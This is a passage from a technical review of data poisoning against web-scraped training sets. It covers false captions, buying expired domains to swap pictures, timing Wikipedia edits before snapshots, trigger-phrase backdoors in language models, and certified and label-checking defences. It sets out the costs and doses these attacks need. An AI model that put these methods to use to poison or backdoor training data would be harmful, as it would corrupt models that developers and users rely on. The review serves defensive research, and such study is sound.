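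These rates come from favourable conditions. The poisoned pictures made up a quarter of the 12,500 pairs, and the researchers used only pictures that had already fooled the captioning model. At a success rate of 72%, an attacker would need to get about 174 pictures into the dataset to produce 125 false captions. In the one model they trained from scratch, the poisoned share was only 2.5%, and 97% of the drawings failed, but that run still used 500 pictures per concept.

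Simple image processing stopped the basic attack, until the researchers redesigned it with the defence in mind.

| Processing before captioning | False captions, basic attack | False captions, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% |
| Blurring | 11% | 42% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% |

A filter that removes pairs whose captions fit their pictures poorly followed the same pattern. It removed every poisoned pair at first but only 6% after the redesign. A stronger method, cleaning each picture with a diffusion model, cut false captions to 1.7%. However, it also blurred the content of unpoisoned pictures so much that developers would have to discard over a quarter of the training data, and cleaning 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card. Choosing at random among captions from three different models, with better-fitting captions more likely to be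 chosen, reduced false captions to 38%, but 60% of the drawings still failed.

The redesigned attack assumes that the attacker knows the captioning model and the defence. Without that knowledge, the standard version worked less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues raised the success rate to 42% against Microsoft's captioning service and 45% against Google's by optimising each picture against eight public image networks at once. After training on the pictures that fooled Microsoft's service, 82% of the resulting drawings failed, compared with 73% for those that fooled Google's. When the researchers reported the problem, Microsoft replied that it had no security impact. The tests of defences and commercial services used only the four pairs of concepts on which the attack worked best, so average concepts would probably be harder to poison.

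Machine-written captions therefore make an attack considerably harder. Writing a false description takes one sentence and no technical skill, but this attack requires computing a change to every picture, and it may fail if the developer switches to a different captioning model.

### What carries over to labels like Clothing1M's

Carlini and Terzis compare their backdoor, which poisoned 0.01% of the training data, with earlier attacks that needed about 1%. This difference is weak evidence that image–text models are far easier to poison than ordinary classifiers, because the earlier attackers could not choose the labels, and the same number of poisoned pictures is a smaller percentage of a larger dataset. One per cent of a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 is 500 pictures, not far from the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used.

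In one respect, a classifier with fixed classes should be easier to poison than a model trained on image–text pairs. Its label "dress" is one of 14 possible answers, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing what a caption means. The attacker also doesn't need varied captions or well-chosen backgrounds, because Clothing1M's rule reduces the whole text to a single class.

The fixed list of labels also helps the defender, because tens of thousands of honest jacket listings all carry the same label. Honest captions for sheep all differ, and Shan and colleagues argue that such variety makes honest training data update the model in inconsistent directions. Many models for Clothing1M also use noisy-label learning, which the CLIP experiments lacked in their basic form. A method such as DivideMix would probably ignore the label of an isolated false listing.

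The single-picture result is the most likely to carry over. Shafahi and colleagues expected a classifier to memorise a wrongly labelled target picture, and a few false listings with the same photograph might make a Clothing1M model misclassify it. Nobody has measured how many it would take. The attack would also have limited practical value, because it helps the attacker only if someone later shows the model the same picture or a very similar one.

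The evidence supports only a rough range for how many false listings it would take to make a model mislabel a style of clothing. For a style with 300 correctly labelled pictures, the sheep experiment, which used about one false pair for each correct one, would suggest about 300 false listings. The plain attack on text-to-image models, which used 500 false pairs against 2,260 correct ones, would suggest about 66. The lower figure is a poor guide to how many listings would make a classifier call one style of jacket a dress, because that experiment used a different kind of model and counted any failure by the model as a successful attack.

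## Measurements of how much of a web dataset an outsider can control

A few hundred false pairs help an attacker only if they get into the training data, and most poisoning experiments insert them directly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, measured how much of a real dataset an outsider could control. It studied two methods, neither of which uses false tags.

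### Buying expired domains

Many image–text datasets contain only captions and web addresses, because the pictures are too large or legally too risky for maintainers to copy and share. Website owners rent their domain names by the year, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the domain and decide what its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different pictures at the same address.

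"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" checked every domain in ten datasets with DNS lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. It counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale.

| Dataset | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Buyable pictures, roughly | Downloads per month |
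|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 million | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 million | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 | 33 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
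| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 | 7 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |

The shares of each dataset that could be bought and the download counts are minimum estimates. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of any one of the ten datasets, or about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

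Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, so some of the first domains had time to lapse.

Swapping a picture affects only people who download it afterwards. To count them, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering every request for a picture with an error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains and at least half of its requests were for those pictures. By this strict test, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months.

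Searches of two datasets found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In Conceptual Captions, one domain had a new owner and returned different pictures, but the owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. A similar search of LAION-400M found nothing malicious, although it covered only a sample of the domains with changed pictures.

### How a swapped picture differs from a false tag

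Swapping pictures and writing false text give an attacker different kinds of control.

| | False tag or description | Swapped picture |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | The picture and its words | The picture only |
| When the attacker must act | Before the crawl | Before a user downloads the listed pictures |
| Whether the pair enters the dataset | Uncertain | Certain for later downloads, unless the user checks for changes |
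| Filters used to build the dataset | The false pair must pass them | The original picture has already passed them |
| Effect on stored datasets such as WebVision | Possible before the crawl | None |

The $60 buys whichever captions the previous owners left behind, so it is not an estimate of the price of a false-tagging attack. Those 41,000 captions might include thousands that mention a common object and none that mention a particular finch. A false tagger can write the finch's name but can't be sure that the crawler will collect the photograph.

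The CLIP filter used to build LAION-400M removed pairs in which the caption fitted the picture poorly. A false description would have to pass that filter, but a picture swapped after the filter had run would not.

The three face datasets are the most similar to Clothing1M and WebVision because each address has a fixed label, a person's name. For $1,000, a buyer could have put the wrong person's face at about 600 of FaceScrub's labeled addresses. The researchers did not train a face recognition model to measure the effect.

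### The CLIP test

The researchers tested swapped pictures on CLIP, using the LAION-400M dataset. With 1,000 swaps for each picture, they misled the model on six of ten chosen pictures. All the captions they needed, for target labels such as "apple", were on domains that cost at most $1,000 altogether.

In a second test, the researchers tried to get harmless pictures blocked by Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which uses CLIP to compare each picture with a list of forbidden concepts. They paired each of ten such pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION's index marks as unsafe. The filter then wrongly flagged nine of the ten. This may be an easier goal, since the picture only has to come close to any one of the forbidden concepts, while in the first test the target label had to score higher than 999 others.

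Each attack changed a tiny share of the data:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{400{,}000{,}000}=0.0000025=0.00025\%.$$

The paper's main text gives this figure, but an appendix prints 0.000025%, which is ten times too small. Because training CLIP is expensive, the researchers ran all twenty attacks in one model. About 20,000 pictures, or 0.005% of that model's training data, were therefore swapped.

With only ten pictures and one trained model, the success rates are imprecise. If the trials were independent, six successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. The test also used only one dose, 1,000 pictures, so it does not establish how few would have been enough. Carlini and Terzis succeeded 40% of the time with three false pairs in three million. The same share of LAION-400M would be about 400 pairs, so 1,000 is more than enough whether success depends on the share of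 false pairs or on their number.

### Editing a page just before a snapshot

The second route, frontrunning, targets sites that publish scheduled copies of themselves. Many text datasets use snapshots of Wikipedia, whose editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But if a malicious edit is on a page when the snapshot process copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and works through its articles in a regular order for most of a day. Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict when the snapshot would reach an article to within about half an hour. An attacker has to edit the article before then, but late enough that editors don't have time to undo the change. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that malicious edits to 6.5% of articles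 could survive into a snapshot. They used only past records and did not edit any articles.

The same estimate for Wikipedias in 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than the English one. Real attacks would poison much less, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users.

Precise timing matters less for false tags than for Wikipedia edits. Frontrunning is useful on Wikipedia because editors revert malicious edits quickly, whereas many of the wrong landmark tags that Kennedy and colleagues found on Flickr had stayed up.

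### Two defences and what they miss

The researchers propose guarding against swapped pictures by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture with its address. The hash is a checksum that an attacker cannot feasibly match with a different file. The user's software computes the hash of each downloaded picture and discards the picture if its hash differs from the published one.

Checking hashes would also reject harmless changes, such as resizing or compression, which websites often make to pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had their original hash. Checking hashes would therefore have discarded 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those still available. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of these pictures, but an attacker can design a different picture to match the original's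 perceptual hash.

A site can defend against frontrunning by copying its pages in random order, or by holding each copy for a while and applying any corrections that trusted editors make before it is released. Wikipedia's editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If a snapshot visited articles in random order over 24 hours, a malicious edit made at the start would last on average for about a tenth of that time, so roughly 90% of articles would be safe from such edits. Holding copies for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

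Neither defence detects text that was already false when the crawler first found it. If a Flickr user tags a photograph of a sparrow "brambling" and a crawler collects it, the image's hash will match on every later download because the picture has not changed, so the false pair passes the check. Random order makes no difference to a tag that has been online for a year, and a delay helps only if somebody corrects the tag before the delay ends.

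Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that general web crawls have no trusted original to compare with. They mention the option of trusting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. This would work better for news photographs and stock images than for pictures from Flickr or a small shop, where a correctly captioned picture may appear only once.

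### What maintainers adopted

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets (the four LAION datasets and the two Conceptual Captions datasets) added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check them to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. According to img2dataset's page, one machine can download and process 100 million addresses in 20 hours. At that speed, it could fetch LAION-400M in about three and a half days.

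Publishing hashes does not ensure that people check them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem with Wikipedia's snapshots, but the paper does not report any change to the procedure.

Two arXiv searches found no later study that repeats the count of expired domains, so the figures from 2022 and 2023 remain the best available. These figures no longer exactly describe the current LAION datasets. LAION-5B, which combined the three largest datasets in the table, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in it. LAION (2024) replaced it with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version that still consists of text and links.

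Some datasets are still distributed as links. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captions and addresses that leaves each user to download the pictures. The list includes a hash for each picture, but the hash doesn't protect against changes made before CommonPool's makers downloaded the picture. They took the captions and addresses from copies of the web dating from 2014 to 2022 and downloaded the pictures later. If a domain changed hands in between, the new owner's picture could have entered the dataset next to the old caption, with a valid hash.

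Later projects removed or replaced dead links. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 pairs from a version of Re-LAION-5B and kept only those whose links still worked, because many did not. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt a set of 100,000 pictures from old links, using checks designed to catch incomplete files and error pages, and replaced each failed link with another. Checks like these do not stop split-view poisoning, because the new owner of an expired domain can make its links work again and return a complete picture of something else.

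Developers still crawl lists of web addresses on a large scale. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl with 941 million target addresses from DataComp, the project that produced CommonPool. Machine-written captions would weaken an attack that only swaps the image, just as they weaken a false description.

### A fixed number or a fixed share?

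Larger datasets are harder to poison if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, but easier if it needs a fixed number of examples, because there are more places to insert the same few hundred.

The largest test of this question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), used language models. A team that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

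The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of the training text at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 poisoned documents.

The result also held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed, so the constant number is unlikely to be just a side effect of larger models learning faster.

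But the extra data in these experiments did not contradict the attack. Ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so more of it gives the model no examples of the right response to that trigger. A false tagger who wants jackets classified as dresses faces a different problem, because a larger crawl also brings in more correctly labelled jackets. A simple formula separates the two cases:

$$m\approx m_0+c\,h,$$

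where $m$ is the number of false examples needed, $m_0$ is the number that would be enough if nothing contradicted them, $h$ is the number of honest examples of the same thing, and $c$ is how many false examples it takes to offset each honest one. For a new trigger, $h$ is zero and the number stays fixed. For a style of jacket, $h$ may grow with the dataset. If a million pictures include 300 honest examples of the style, ten million with the same mix include 3,000, and an attacker who must match them needs ten times as many false ones.

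The image experiments fit this distinction, though none tested it directly. Carlini and Terzis used a new trigger for their backdoor, and its success depended mainly on the number of patched pictures. Shan and colleagues attacked concepts that already had correctly labelled examples, and found that the number of optimised pictures needed grew in proportion to the amount of clean data.

Yao and colleagues' result is less clear. They kept the poisoning rate fixed while enlarging the dataset, and their attacks became more successful before levelling off. Success should not have risen if it depended only on the share of false captions, but the larger datasets also gave the model more to learn from in general, and the test did not hold the number of false captions fixed. Yao and colleagues also needed more false captions on the Flickr collection YFCC than on the cleaner Conceptual Captions, and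 suggest that noise made the false association harder to learn. The right number for Clothing1M may therefore not be 250, since more than a third of its labels are wrong.

Souly and colleagues warn that they tested only a narrow set of backdoors, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with false labels. It would keep the number of mislabelled jackets fixed while adding correctly labelled jackets in one set of runs and unrelated clothes in another.

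A larger dataset may not be much harder to attack if most of its growth comes from new classes. WebVision 2.0 has more than six times as many training pictures as the first version but five times as many classes, so the average class grew only from about 2,440 pictures to 3,200. Even if an attacker needed false pictures equal to a fixed share of the honest ones in a class, the number needed would rise by only about a third.

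## What can be proved about learning from partly false labels

An experiment can show that an attack works, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for a particular picture cannot change if an attacker corrupts at most a stated number of training examples. It rules out every successful attack on that prediction within that limit, including unknown ones.

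A certified prediction is stable but can still be wrong. For example, if a model learned from honest sellers to call sweaters knitwear, that mistake could be certified. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model both classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of corruptions.

### Flipped labels and added pictures

Some certificates cover an attacker who can only change the labels of pictures already in the dataset. Others cover an attacker who adds or removes whole examples. False tagging counts as adding, because the uploader supplies a new picture along with its false text.

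When a proof covers additions and removals, a flipped label counts as two changes, since it removes a correctly labelled picture and adds a wrongly labelled one. A false tag can also count twice if the crawler limits its results, as WebVision's did on Flickr. Each falsely tagged photograph in a full list would push out a genuine one, so 100 of them would count as 200 changes.

### Partition voting

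Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certified predictions against pictures being added to or removed from the training data. They used a fixed rule to split the data into $k$ parts. In their experiments, the rule summed each picture's pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by $k$. They trained a separate model on each part and let the models vote, with ties going to the class listed first.

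The rule must assign each picture to a part based only on the picture itself, so that a new picture enters one part and can change only one vote. If the rule assigned pictures in order of arrival, one new picture at the front could move all the later ones into different parts and change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the pictures in each part and fixed the random choices.

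The worst thing that one false picture can do is move a vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the prediction is therefore safe against

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. The brackets mean rounding down. The term $\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ comes earlier in the list and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise.

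Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph of a jacket. "Jacket" gets 30 votes, "dress" gets 14, and the other six are scattered.

| False pictures added | Worst-case votes, jacket to dress | Winner if "jacket" is first in the list | Winner if "dress" is first in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 to 14 | Jacket | Jacket |
| 7 | 23 to 21 | Jacket | Jacket |
| 8 | 22 to 22 | Jacket | Dress |
| 9 | 21 to 23 | Dress | Dress |

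The certificate is eight if "jacket" comes first and seven if "dress" does. Both figures assume that every false picture enters a different part and that one false picture is enough to change a model's vote. A real attack would probably need many more false pictures.

A developer can compute the certificate from the data as collected, even if some of it is already false. If the certificate is eight and an attacker planted at most eight of the pictures, models trained without those pictures would have given the same answer.

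### How large the certificates are

With $k$ votes, no certificate can cover more than $k/2$ changes. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each model fewer pictures to learn from. The last column of the table gives the number of changes for which Levine and Feizi could certify correct answers on half of the test pictures.

| Dataset | Attack | Parts | Pictures per part | Accuracy without an attack | Changes certified |
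|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Added or removed pictures | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | Added or removed pictures | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| MNIST | Flipped labels | 3,000 | 20 | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed pictures | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed pictures | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flipped labels | 50 | 1,000 | 90.89% | 25 |
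| CIFAR-10 | Flipped labels | 1,000 | 50 | 89.02% | 392 |

Handwritten digits are simple enough for this method to work with tiny parts of the training data. Models trained on about 20 digits each were right only half the time, but 3,000 of them voting together reached 93% accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the best certificate covered 392 flipped labels but only nine added pictures. To defend against flips, Levine and Feizi let every model use visual features learned from all 50,000 pictures without their labels. Each model then needed labels only for its own part of the data. With 50 labels each, these models averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 23% for models trained on 50 labelled pictures alone.

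This method works only if the pictures are trustworthy. A false tagger's picture would join the shared collection and could affect every model at once, so the figure of 392 does not apply to false tagging. In principle, a developer could avoid this by learning the features from a separate collection that outsiders cannot reach. An added picture would then affect only one model again, and the certificates might be much larger than nine.

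Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, doubled the CIFAR-10 certificates without losing accuracy by changing the data augmentation, the altered copies of pictures used in training. They also conjecture that if the best possible method needs $n$ clean examples to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ corrupted examples in a dataset of $N$. At that level, a random sample of $n$ examples contains about one corrupted example on average. They have proved the conjecture only for some simplified problems.

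The conjecture suggests that rare targets are hard to protect. Suppose 300 pictures in a million show a certain style of jacket, and a model needs to see ten of them because other jackets don't help. A sample of about 33,000 pictures would contain about ten, so $N/n$ is about 30. This figure is rough because the conjecture leaves a constant factor unspecified, but it depends on the number of honest examples of the style, not on the size of the whole dataset.

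### Smoothing over labels

An earlier method covers only flipped labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, start from the idea of training a model many times, flipping each label at random with probability $q$ before each run, and taking a majority vote. If an attacker has already flipped a few labels, the random flips largely hide the difference, so a large majority survives. With two classes, if the winner gets a share $p$ of the votes, the prediction is safe against $r$ flips as long as

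$$r\le\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}.$$

For a majority of 99.9%, the formula certifies 34 flips if $q$ is 40% but only one if $q$ is 10%. A higher $q$ adds more random noise, which hides more of the attacker's flips but also makes a 99.9% majority harder to reach. A slower calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same majority.

Training thousands of models to vote on each prediction would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear classifier on fixed features. Its prediction depends on a weighted sum of the training labels, which let them calculate a bound on the vote without retraining. On CIFAR-10, they certified that the predictions for half of the test pictures would stay correct if an attacker flipped up to 175 training labels.

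They also tested a classifier that separates dogs from fish, trained on 1,800 pictures. For more than 99% of test pictures, their attack could change an undefended model's answer by flipping at most 23 training labels. The smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips. But the proof assumes that the set of pictures and their features are fixed, so it does not cover a newly uploaded picture.

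### Exact certificates for neural networks

A model may withstand far more label flips than partition voting or smoothing certifies. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly whether a given number of flips could change a prediction. Their method uses the fact that an infinitely wide neural network, trained in a certain way, behaves like a support vector machine. This turns the search for the worst flips into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

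The problem can become exponentially harder as the number of labels grows, so Sabanayagam and colleagues tested the method on graphs (datasets of linked items) with only 10 or 20 labelled items per class.

They also compared an attacker who can choose different flips for each test item with one who must use the same flips for all of them. On a dataset with 20 labels, no prediction was safe from four flips chosen for it alone. When the attacker had to use the same four flips for every item, over 40% of the predictions made by the graph networks they tested were safe. The first result is the relevant one for targeted poisoning, because an attacker who wants only one style of jacket misclassified can choose flips just for that purpose.

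Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They restricted training so strongly that a label's influence depends only on how similar its picture is to the test picture. With two classes, the worst attack is then easy to find: flip the most influential labels first until the prediction changes. On CIFAR-10, some correct predictions remained certified against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi, who split the training data into 1,000 parts, could certify none against more than 500 flips, the maximum for that many parts.

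Mohgaonkar and colleagues also improved partition voting by calculating how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. In one CIFAR-10 test, splitting the data into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 flips, while splitting it into 1,000 parts gave 173. Very small parts can therefore make a robust model easier to attack.

These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, though the approximation improves as a real network gets wider. They also cover only flipped labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes certificates for an attacker who can make any change to a small number of training examples, and suggests combining these certificates with partition voting.

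### How many dishonest labelers a crowd can contain

Research on crowdsourcing counts dishonest workers rather than false labels. It usually assumes that several workers label the same item, so their answers can be compared.

Suppose two honest workers answer yes-or-no questions independently, and one is wrong 10% of the time and the other 20%. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

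$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74.$$

With enough workers, an algorithm can infer each worker's error rate from these rates of agreement, without knowing any true answers. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, proved that this is possible even if nearly half the workers collude and choose their answers however they like. Of $n$ workers, at least $n/2+2$ must be honest, make their errors independently and be right more than half the time. A crowd of 100 can therefore include up to 48 dishonest workers. If the crowd splits into two equal groups, the rates of agreement may not reveal which is honest.

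Their guarantee needs most pairs of workers to have many tasks in common. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, allowed much less overlap, provided that the organiser assigns the tasks at random. The share of dishonest workers that their method can tolerate is about

$$\frac{1}{2\ln(\ln n)},$$

which is 26% for 1,000 workers and still 16% for ten billion. They warn that on review sites such as Yelp, where users choose what to rate, even a few dishonest users might distort the result if the overlap is small. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that could in principle tolerate a dishonest majority, but it needs extra information about the tasks or workers.

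Text on the web rarely meets these conditions. A Flickr photograph usually has one uploader, and a product picture has one seller. If two uploaders have never labelled the same picture, their rate of agreement is undefined. Dawson and Polikar make the same objection to crowdsourcing methods and use trained models to fill in the missing labels.

It is also risky to assume an honest majority when anyone can open several accounts. A crowd like BibSonomy's, in which 92% of users were spammers, could fall far outside the limits of Kleindessner and Awasthi's proof, even if every picture had many labels.

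### Certified numbers and the size of a crawl

The attacks in the earlier worked examples used between 100 and 722 false pictures. A certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, so certifying a prediction against 100 additions takes at least 200 parts, even if all the models agree.

| Attack | False pictures | Minimum number of parts | Average pictures per class in each part |
|---|---|---|---|
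| False tags for one WebVision query | 100 | 200 | 12 |
| False listings for one style in Clothing1M | 300 | 600 | 119 |
| False listings making up 1% of a Clothing1M class | 722 | 1,444 | 49 |

WebVision would be very difficult to protect in this way, because each model would have to learn 1,000 classes from about 12 pictures per class. If the false photographs also pushed out honest ones, the developer would need 400 parts, with only six pictures per class. Clothing1M looks more promising, because if it were split into 600 parts, each model would have slightly more pictures per class than the CIFAR-10 models that together reached 70% accuracy. But more than a third of Clothing1M's labels are wrong, whereas CIFAR-10's are clean, so the Clothing1M models would rarely all agree.

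The largest of these tests of partition voting had far fewer parts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, divided 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures into between 3 and 16 parts, so no prediction could have a certificate above eight. Training time was not the obstacle, because they used smaller networks and trained all 16 models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. However, classifying new pictures took several times as long.

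Partition voting becomes stronger as a dataset grows. A developer with ten times as many pictures of the same kind can make ten times as many parts of the same size, and the certificates should grow in proportion. This would help even against backdoors. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every dataset size to attack a single model, but with partition voting an attacker would have to corrupt more models as the dataset grew, using at least one poisoned example for each.

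A certificate is useful only if the developer has some reason to think that the number of false pictures is below its limit. Crowdsourcing platforms can limit how many labels each worker supplies, but a developer who crawls the open web can't limit how many pictures each person uploads. If a prediction is certified against 500 added pictures and the attacker adds 600, the proof no longer applies, although the attack may still fail.

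## Tests of defences that compare each label with its image

A false tag doesn't match its picture, so software can look for mismatches before or during training, even if the developer doesn't know how many falsely tagged pictures an attacker has uploaded. Researchers have tested many versions of this defence. Their tests on Clothing1M and WebVision involved only accidental errors, and the tests with deliberate attacks used other datasets.

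### Correction with a clean subset

Xiao and colleagues built Clothing1M to test a method that corrects web labels with the help of a clean subset. The method sorts labels into three kinds:

- A noise-free label is correct.
- A random label is equally likely to be any of the other 13 classes, for example because the text belongs to a different picture.
- A confusing label names one of the few classes that sellers often mix up with the true one, such as "windbreaker" for a down coat.

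Two networks examine each picture $x$. One estimates its true class $y$, and the other estimates which kind of label $z$ it is likely to have. If the web label is $\tilde y$, the method then calculates

$$p(y\mid\tilde y,x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\sum_{z}p(\tilde y\mid y,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

The formula gives a class a high probability if the picture looks like that class and pictures of that class often receive the picture's web label. In one example, a picture had the web label "windbreaker", but the first network gave it a 94% chance of showing a down coat and a 4% chance of showing a windbreaker. The formula put the chances at 75% for a down coat and 11% for a windbreaker. The classifier then trained on these probabilities instead of the web label.

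Xiao and colleagues first trained both networks on the clean subset, which they also used to work out which classes sellers confuse. In the main training, they repeated the clean pictures until there was one for every two others. Without this repetition, accuracy dropped significantly.

| Training data and method | Accuracy on Clothing1M |
|---|---|
| Clean subset only | 72.63% |
| Clean subset, plus the million pictures without their labels | 73.04% |
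| Clean subset, plus the million pictures with every label taken as correct | 75.30% |
| The same data, corrected with one table of confusions for all pictures | 76.22% |
| The same data, corrected with the three kinds of label | 78.24% |

False labels that imitate ordinary mistakes would fit the method's assumptions. Honest sellers label 27% of vests "dress", so the method would treat a planted vest with that label as one more confusing label. Checking a sample by hand wouldn't expose the attack either. If an attacker added 300 such listings to a million, a hand-checked subset of 47,570 pictures would include about 14 of them, among roughly 900 honest mistakes of the same kind.

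The method might still undo the attack, because it accounts for this mistake and gives the label "dress" little weight when the first network clearly recognises a vest. The risk is greater for a style that the clean subset hardly covers. A style that appears 300 times in a million pictures would appear only about 14 times in the clean subset, which the repetition raises to about 150. By simple counting, an attacker would then need about 450 false listings, instead of 300, to match the number of correct examples.

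A stranger error, such as a shawl labelled "underwear", would count as random. The method checks each picture separately, so it cannot detect that hundreds of supposedly random errors give the same wrong label to the same style.

Later methods needed less human work. *CleanNet* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) used only yes-or-no judgements of whether a label was right. Its network compares each picture with a learned summary of its class and gives poor matches less weight in training. On Clothing1M, this raised the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the noisy labels from 68.94% to 74.69%. On WebVision, where another model made the judgements instead of people, accuracy rose from 67.76% to 69.14%.

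### Comparing a picture with its neighbours

A developer without checked labels can compare each picture's label with those of similar pictures. The $k$ nearest neighbours of picture $i$, written $\mathcal N_k(i)$, are the $k$ pictures for which a network computes the most similar features. The neighbour score is the share of them that have a different label:

$$d(i)=\frac{\text{number of pictures in }\mathcal N_k(i)\text{ labelled differently from }i}{k}.$$

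Suppose a photograph of a vest has the label "dress", and four of its five nearest neighbours have the label "vest". Its score is 0.8, so a developer who deletes everything above 0.5 would delete it.

But the rule can also help the attacker. If 60% of the pictures of one style of vest are falsely labelled "dress", each of those labels differs from only about 40% of its neighbours' labels, so the picture stays in the dataset. Each correct label differs from about 60%, so its picture is removed. By simple counting, the check fails once the wrong label becomes the most common one. It should be more useful against backdoors, which can work while the false labels are still a minority.

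A prototype check compares each picture with the average of every class. If $s_c$ is the picture's similarity to the average for pictures labelled $c$, and $\ell$ is the picture's own label, the score is

$$\Big(\max_c s_c\Big)-s_\ell.$$

An image of a vest might have a similarity of 0.8 to the average vest and 0.5 to the average dress. It would score 0.3 if labelled "dress" and zero if labelled "vest".

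A few hundred falsely labelled pictures can make up most of the nearest neighbours of pictures in one style, but they hardly change the average of a class with 70,000 pictures. A prototype check might therefore resist an attack on one style better than a neighbour check, as long as pictures in that style look more like the average of their own class than that of any other.

### An audit of the FLIP backdoor

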